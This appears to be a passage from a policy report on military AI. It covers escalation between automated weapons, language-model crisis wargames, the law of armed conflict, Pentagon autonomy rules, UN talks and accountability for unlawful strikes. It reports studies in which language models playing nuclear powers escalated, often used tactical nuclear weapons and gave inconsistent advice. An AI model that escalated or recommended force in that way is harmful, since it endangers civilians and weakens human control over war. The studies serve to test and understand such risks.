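Speed affects how far the conflict grows before someone can change the rules, but doesn't determine whether it grows. The table assumes that the product is 1.2 and that leaders need ten minutes to understand the situation and intervene.

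| Time per exchange | Time for ten exchanges | Growth before leaders intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 60 hours | None |
| 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 1.4 times |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 6 times |
| 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 38 times |
| 3 seconds | 30 seconds | No meaningful figure |

At three seconds per exchange, the formula gives growth by a factor of several thousand trillion. One limit of the model is that both sides would run out of weapons long before that. It also assumes fixed multiples, although a government may become more cautious as the danger grows. In Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race model, developed between the world wars, for example, rising costs slow each side's buildup.

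A single number for intensity also hides thresholds. Killing the first sailor is a different kind of act from destroying another drone, even with the same weapon. The model is useful for understanding feedback, but it can't predict a war, because it also ignores allies, geography and the possibility that a large response will make the opponent stop.

Many automated responses don't contribute to escalation. A radio that changes channel to escape a jammer, or a drone that flies around a radar, gives the opponent little reason to attack. Because software doesn't feel pride, engineers can also program it to respond with less force each time. The risk of escalation is highest when each side's automated systems can damage something the other side values.

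### RAND's wargame

RAND's 2020 report describes a wargame in which people played China, the United States and its allies in a future East Asian conflict with large numbers of autonomous systems. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation (2020) gives a move-by-move account. China followed its AI's instructions and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations, sank an uncrewed cargo ship and shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the game's first deaths. China answered with a large missile attack on their fleets.

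The game illustrates two of the routes to escalation. The Americans couldn't interpret a move that software had proposed, and China may have considered its attacks on uncrewed vehicles fairly safe because they killed nobody. RAND also reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but the turning points in the foundation's account were mostly human decisions. Earlier in the game, Japanese and American warships switched their missile defences to fully autonomous operation during an exercise, and China only watched.

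RAND judged that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did most of the fighting. It was most likely when those roles were reversed, as they roughly were on China's side of the wargame. However, the more cautious American and Japanese approach left the initiative to China. A military that accepts this finding might delegate more decisions to software even though it understands the risk.

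This was one game about technology that neither country had fielded at scale, and other players might have chosen differently. The game is useful for finding ways a crisis could go wrong, but not for estimating how often they would occur.

### Language models in simulated crises

More recent experiments replace the human players with language models. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models lead invented nations. According to a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, each simulation began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. On each simulated day, the models chose actions that ranged from sending messages to launching nuclear weapons, and a separate model described the consequences. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these models escalated, often suddenly, and that a few runs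 ended in nuclear use.

In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared how language models and national security experts responded to a simulated crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario. These studies showed that the problem was worth investigating, but newer models have replaced the ones they tested.

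In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, tested newer models in a longer and more elaborate game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war.

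At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached the higher levels in the games it played.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes or beyond | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model made a concession, although they sometimes reduced the violence. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features.

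The game's rules partly explain these results. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, so escalating could help a model win. Random accidents also had a 5–15% chance of raising a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only escalate actions, never de-escalate them. Accidents caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars, both of them GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 had chosen very aggressive actions in those turns, but not strategic nuclear war itself.

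Nuclear use also appears more common when measured as a share of games rather than a share of actions. An average game contained about 31 actions. If each action had an independent 10% chance of involving a nuclear strike, 96% of games would include at least one strike. The models' behaviour is still alarming, because a real crisis might also involve many chances to make a mistake.

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in the War on the Rocks article *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games provide information about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They think the models may escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less about accepting defeat or ending a war. This explanation is plausible but hard to test without access to the training data.

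Jensen and colleagues used a different design and found far less nuclear use. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. The models chose nuclear use in less than 2% of the answers about escalation, and either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23%, depending on the model. This combined share averaged about 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States, a difference that may partly reflect those countries' real policies.

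The inconsistency of the answers is more relevant to military users. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked only once would not discover that the answer varied.

This benchmark uses single questions with fixed answers, so it can't show what happens when an opponent responds. It also has no human answers for comparison. Some of its researchers work at Scale AI, a Pentagon supplier, but they released the scenarios and answers so others can check the results. Payne's game has an opponent, but it also rewards escalation. The large difference in nuclear use suggests that the design of a test can matter at least as much as the model.

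### What text games show about drones and jammers

These experiments are most relevant to software that advises commanders. An agent that uses intelligence to propose options could answer the same question differently on different runs, or give more aggressive advice when a prompt mentions a deadline. Military prompts will often mention deadlines, so testers should repeat each question with and without time pressure.

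Wargame studies of language models provide almost no direct evidence about the software that steers a drone or controls a jammer. That software is usually a small neural network or a set of rules. It isn't trained on texts about nuclear strategy, and it responds to measurements rather than to arguments about national credibility. It could still escalate a conflict for other reasons, such as a training reward that counts only how many messages the opponent loses.

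A more useful experiment would connect the automated systems of two sides in a simulator. Researchers could vary the strength of one side's action, measure the other's response and estimate the two multiples in the model. They could then add false signals and delays to see when the product rises above 1. No public study appears to have done this with realistic military systems. To run the experiment, each side would have to guess how its opponent's software works.

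### Pauses and nuclear safeguards

An automatic pause could interrupt an escalating exchange between autonomous systems. During the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. A military could similarly require fresh human approval after three automated exchanges or after the first death.

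The comparison with markets has a serious limit, because an exchange can stop every trader at once but no one can pause both sides of a war. A ship that stops defending itself may sink. The pause should therefore apply to counterattacks but not to the interception of incoming weapons.

A force can also limit the strength of its automated responses. If both sides respond with at most 0.9 times the strength of the attack their sensors detect, a 10% overestimate still keeps each response to at most 0.99 times the actual attack, and the exchange slowly fades. One side can achieve this alone by responding weakly enough. Against an opponent that responds with 1.2 times the strength of each attack, it would have to stay below 0.83 times. But an opponent may exploit predictable restraint, as GPT-5.2's opponents did in Payne's games without deadlines, where it lost every game against another model.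 Leaders therefore need the option of a stronger response, but a person should order it.

Keeping autonomous systems away from nuclear command is the most important safeguard, because a mistake there could be irreversible. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These commitments may not cover software that summarises warnings or proposes options, even though that software can influence the leader who makes the final decision.

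Conventional systems can also threaten nuclear forces, even if they play no part in launch decisions. A jammer might disrupt a radar that warns of both conventional and nuclear attacks, or a swarm searching for missile launchers might find nuclear ones. The other side could conclude that the attacker was trying to destroy its nuclear deterrent. Militaries can put known nuclear sites, radars and frequencies on a list that automated systems may not attack, but the list will be incomplete because countries have good reasons to hide some of these assets.

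### The US-China incident channel

When an automated system does something its government didn't intend, officials need a quick way to explain it to the other side. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* reports that the Army plans to develop agents for offensive cyber operations and that experts worry about the risk to civilian networks.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the United States and China would create a communication channel for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two countries also established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom noted that the announcement didn't specify when the channel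 would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the governments would share.

Progress since then has been limited. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that work on the dialogue had begun and that the governments were establishing the channel. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in command. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

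In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, both countries would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He expects an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country to be a likely trigger. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

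The plans focus on advanced AI models, so it is unclear whether the channel would cover a drone that crosses a border or a jammer that disrupts the wrong radar. Even if it did, a message that takes minutes to write and translate couldn't stop an exchange that lasts 30 seconds. The message could still prevent the next exchange by explaining that the action was a mistake, particularly if the sender also stopped the system responsible. The recipient would have to decide whether to believe it, since a government could also call a deliberate attack an accident. Sharing part of the system's log might make the explanation more credible, but militaries would be reluctant to reveal how their software works.

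A crisis channel between two militaries works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Technical staff on duty at all hours could at least exchange basic facts while their leaders decide whether to talk.

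## Law, policy and responsibility

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons or military AI, but the general law of armed conflict applies to both. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes this law and advises on how it applies to new weapons. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, the law covers every means and method of warfare, and military AI includes decision support systems. The law therefore matters for both an agent that only proposes targets and a drone that attacks them, although most policies on autonomous weapons apply only to the drone.

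### Applying the law of armed conflict to an agent

Most of the relevant duties are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its targeting rules as customary law. The protocol places the duties on people, particularly "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so a commander cannot hand them over to software.

The principle of distinction permits attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must assume that the person is one. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, an officer who struck every vehicle flagged by one detector would hit about two other vehicles for each launcher. The law sets no minimum accuracy, and the kind of error matters as well as the rate. Striking an inflatable decoy wastes a missile, while mistaking a bus for a launcher may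 kill civilians. A supplier's single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error, so it is of little use to a legal adviser.

Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a military target is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" that the attacker anticipates. An agent can estimate the harm. If five people live beside a launcher and a strike would give each a 20% chance of dying, the expected toll is one death. Deciding whether that is excessive requires a judgement about the rest of the battle, because destroying the last launcher that threatens a city matters more than destroying one of a hundred. The answer can also change after a strike is approved. If a swarm splits and both halves attack the same launcher, the second strike may endanger the same five people for almost no advantage.

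The duty to take precautions requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Agents could help by comparing more combinations of weapon and timing than staff have time to consider. They may also raise the standard, since it is hard to call a check infeasible if software can do it in seconds. In Minab, for example, an analyst's note about the site was in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. Whether that strike broke the law depends on what its planners knew and could have checked, which the public record does not show.

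Once a drone loses its link, nobody can order it to cancel an attack, so time limits set before launch also help meet this legal duty.

Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. Lawyers can review a type of missile once because every copy behaves in much the same way. An agent may receive a new model or tool, or build up its memory, and the article does not specify how much change makes a weapon new. France and the United States told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that experts still had to work on reviews of modified systems, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

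### The Pentagon's rules on autonomy

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires that the people in charge of a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

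The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase about human judgement has not been clearly defined. The vagueness has some value, because the appropriate level of judgement differs between a gun defending a ship from missiles and a drone hunting trucks. But it also lets officials describe almost any arrangement as appropriate.

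In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which guides how the forces choose what to attack, without public disclosure. The last public edition dates from 2018. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and opponents' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

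These passages come from a new chapter on the future and do not authorise any particular weapon. The document warns against over-reliance on AI output and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them. It holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use. A commander who only monitors the software would therefore be responsible for actions it started, with a veto as the main means of control. This does not clearly conflict with Directive 3000.09, because officials could decide that monitoring is an appropriate level of human judgement.

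The directive is due to change. Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* on 8 June that the president was directing the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum released that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its autonomy policy, according to NDTV. That period ended in September, but no revised directive appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have updated the policy without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best public guide to the rules.

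Congress could make some of the rules harder to change. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the duty to exercise appropriate human judgement into law and explain what it involves. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or shut the system down
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
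- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- testing in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt
- a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

The bill would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not prohibit using AI to choose nuclear targets, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The committee supports autonomous weapons in general and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

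The records of target selection would be the most useful addition for agents, because without them nobody can reconstruct why one truck appeared on a commander's screen and another did not. The office that would have to do the testing has lost much of its staff. These provisions are all still proposals. Congress had apparently not settled the final bill by early December, when Defense Daily reported doubts about congressional support for the new autonomous warfare command.

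### Systems that fall between the definitions

The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon works well for a missile but less well for a system made up of several agents.

| System | Likely status under Directive 3000.09 | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that ranks targets for an officer | Decision support, not a weapon | No |
| Drone that follows a truck a pilot has selected | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
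| Drone that searches an area and attacks trucks matching a description | Autonomous weapon | Yes |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while a person watches | Autonomous weapon, exempt as local defence | No |
| Jammer that chooses which enemy radars to disrupt | Non-lethal force against equipment, exempt | No |

The difference between the first and third rows may be small in practice. Suppose an agent proposes a truck as a target and an officer approves the strike after six seconds, without opening the evidence. The officer has formally selected the target, so the software needs no senior review. If the Pentagon removed the officer, the same software would need that review, even though the targets struck might be nearly the same.

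The Pentagon could close this gap by reviewing any software that proposes specific targets for attack. This would also cover many older tools, such as programs that sort radar contacts, and could overwhelm the reviewers. A narrower rule could require review only when the expected pace of work leaves officers too little time to examine the evidence. But the review would then depend on how a unit uses the software, which the unit could change afterward.

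Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence, which usually excludes temporary jamming. The UN talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, and the directive exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment from senior review. Jamming can still contribute to deaths if it disrupts an airliner's navigation or an ambulance's radio. The protocol also requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations, including jamming, but this gives programmers little guidance on which frequencies to block.

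Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. This seems sensible for strike weapons, where the main distinction still works. For jammers and agents that make recommendations, a review based on the harm a system could cause would probably work better than a longer definition of autonomy.

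### The UN talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts led by Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, worked on possible rules. Its task was to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether the result would be binding. By August 2026 the group had a detailed draft, which the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The draft would have banned the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if its user could not anticipate and limit its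 effects as the law requires. It also set out specific measures for human control and called for testing in realistic and variable conditions.

The ICRC wanted two further rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because software might attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The other would restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while. The bus is a lawful target only while it serves the military, and an agent working from an hour-old report could strike it after it has returned to civilian use. The same delay is less dangerous with a missile launcher, which remains a military object.

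Forces have mostly used such weapons within limits similar to these. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that existing autonomous weapons generally operate against military objects in places without civilians, often under human supervision. It warns that swarms, AI in targeting, and looser limits on targets and locations could erode that practice.

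The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, after late changes to the draft. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced these changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama said the report lacked guidance on how to apply human control in practice. The Ukrainian outlet RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. The United States praised the adopted text for explaining why human judgement and control are necessary. Governments agreed on the principle of human control but removed some of the detail needed to check whether a force was following it.

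The review conference of November 2026 had to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed mandate weakened over the week.

| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
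| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty, so the word "elaborate" does not rule one out. But that mandate specified a convention, whereas the mandate on autonomous weapons allows an instrument of any kind. The expert group now has two years to draft the instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC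 regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

The ICRC noted that 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee in October for a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. Such a vote does not bind the states that oppose it. Supporters could write a treaty outside the CCW, as earlier coalitions did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it could still influence their allies and suppliers, but it would not bind the three countries themselves, which are developing many of the most advanced systems. South Korea and India warned in September that separate processes could fragment the rules.

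### American, Russian, Chinese and European positions

Russia opposes new restrictions most openly. It told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons, that they could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control over them. According to Løvold, its delegation to the November conference had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

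The United States also resists a binding treaty, but accounts of its conduct differ. Løvold, whose newsletter is published by the advocacy group Lex International, says the United States and Russia both gradually weakened the text. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*, relays diplomats' view that Russia was filibustering while the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept. Both accounts may be right, since a delegation can want an agreement but prefer a weak one. In September the United States asked for several years, more meetings and expert subgroups. The remaining legal questions justify some of that time, but forces are fielding new systems much faster than the experts are meeting.

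China told the September meeting that it supported developing rules within the CCW, and Bot Mutiny lists it among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, but it has defined the weapons it would prohibit very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, it listed five characteristics of unacceptable systems: they are lethal, act without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and evolve beyond human expectations by learning. If a ban applied only to weapons with all five, any weapon that could be switched off would be exempt. China could therefore support a treaty that restricts few of the swarms or decision aids in its procurement notices.

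European governments are divided over a treaty. Austria, Belgium and Ireland want one, while Bot Mutiny lists Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. France had sounded more flexible in September, when it said the next mandate could be for negotiations but that it would work towards a mandate everyone could accept. Britain's 2022 policy rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

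### Limits set by AI companies

Some limits on military AI come from the companies that supply it. OpenAI, for example, limited the use of its technology to voice control in the Pentagon's drone competition, but no public information shows whether the entrant it supported complied.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is more serious. According to NDTV, the company insisted that AI was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. But Hegseth's January memorandum had required new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. The June report carried by NDTV still described Anthropic as a supplier to the Pentagon's classified networks.

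There is a good argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. A commander also needs to know that a supplier won't withdraw a tool during a war. But Amodei's objection was partly about reliability, a technical question that the supplier may be well placed to judge and that the military should test. Similarly, a manufacturer that warned an air force not to fly a new engine above a certain altitude would not be taking over military policy, and the air force should test that warning too.

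The limits AI companies set on military use of their models are weak protection by themselves. A company may not be able to see what its model does on a classified network, and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor with fewer restrictions. Any military can also run an open model on its own computers without a supplier's permission. If governments want a limit to last, they need to put it in law or in the design of the weapon.

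### Who is responsible for an unlawful strike

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. He reasoned that the programmer could not foresee the act, the commander could not control it, and punishing a machine would be meaningless. Critics of autonomous weapons often call this the responsibility gap.

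Having a human in the loop did little to produce individual accountability when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. No AI agent was involved. The ship's computer system correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but sailors reported that it was descending, and the captain gave the order to fire. No officer faced a criminal trial. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed a lawsuit against the government and makers of the ship's weapon systems. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to victims' families without admitting legal liability.

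An agent would change the possible routes to responsibility in different ways.

| Who might be responsible | What a court would need to find | Effect of using an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Commander, for his own decision | He intended an unlawful attack or, under some courts' rules, recklessly accepted the risk | A surprising error is a defence, but ignoring a known fault is not |
| Commander, for his subordinates | He knew or should have known of their crimes and failed to act | Software is not a subordinate who can commit a crime |
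| State | Its forces broke an international obligation | Very little |
| Manufacturer | A defect or negligence caused the harm | The cause may be hard to trace through several agents |

Sparrow's argument is strongest for criminal law. Suppose an engineer connects a new tool, a tester approves the system after 300 trials, a commander sets the search area and an operator misses a warning. Each decision might be reasonable by itself, but together they could lead the system to kill a family in a civilian truck. A court might find that no one had the intent or recklessness that a war crime requires. The same can happen when human staff pass on a mistake, but agents may make it more common by spreading decisions among more people and programs.

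A commander is much easier to hold responsible if he knew about the danger. If he knew that two-thirds of a drone's alarms were false in tests and still sent it to attack every vehicle it flagged in a busy town, he could not plausibly blame the software. This gives forces an incentive to keep test results from commanders, because a commander who never sees them can more easily claim surprise. Requiring commanders to receive and sign for the results before a mission would remove that excuse.

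State responsibility leaves the smallest gap in accountability. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and launching an autonomous weapon is such an act. Victims do not have to identify the guilty engineer or prove that the software intended anything. Enforcement is difficult because they still need a court with jurisdiction or a government willing to pay compensation.

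Military manufacturers are hard to sue, at least in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over a design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew about. That defence may be weaker for an agent, because nobody can specify its behaviour as precisely as the shape of a helicopter door, the part at issue in *Boyle*. However, the *Vincennes* lawsuit failed because it arose from combat, and the same obstacle would apply to lawsuits over agents used in combat.

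Responsibility can therefore still be assigned, though an individual may often escape punishment. Forces could make this less likely by naming, before each mission, the officer who accepts the risk and by keeping the records of target selection that the Senate committee proposed. Those records would also help victims make a claim against the state, provided the government released them or a court could order it to.
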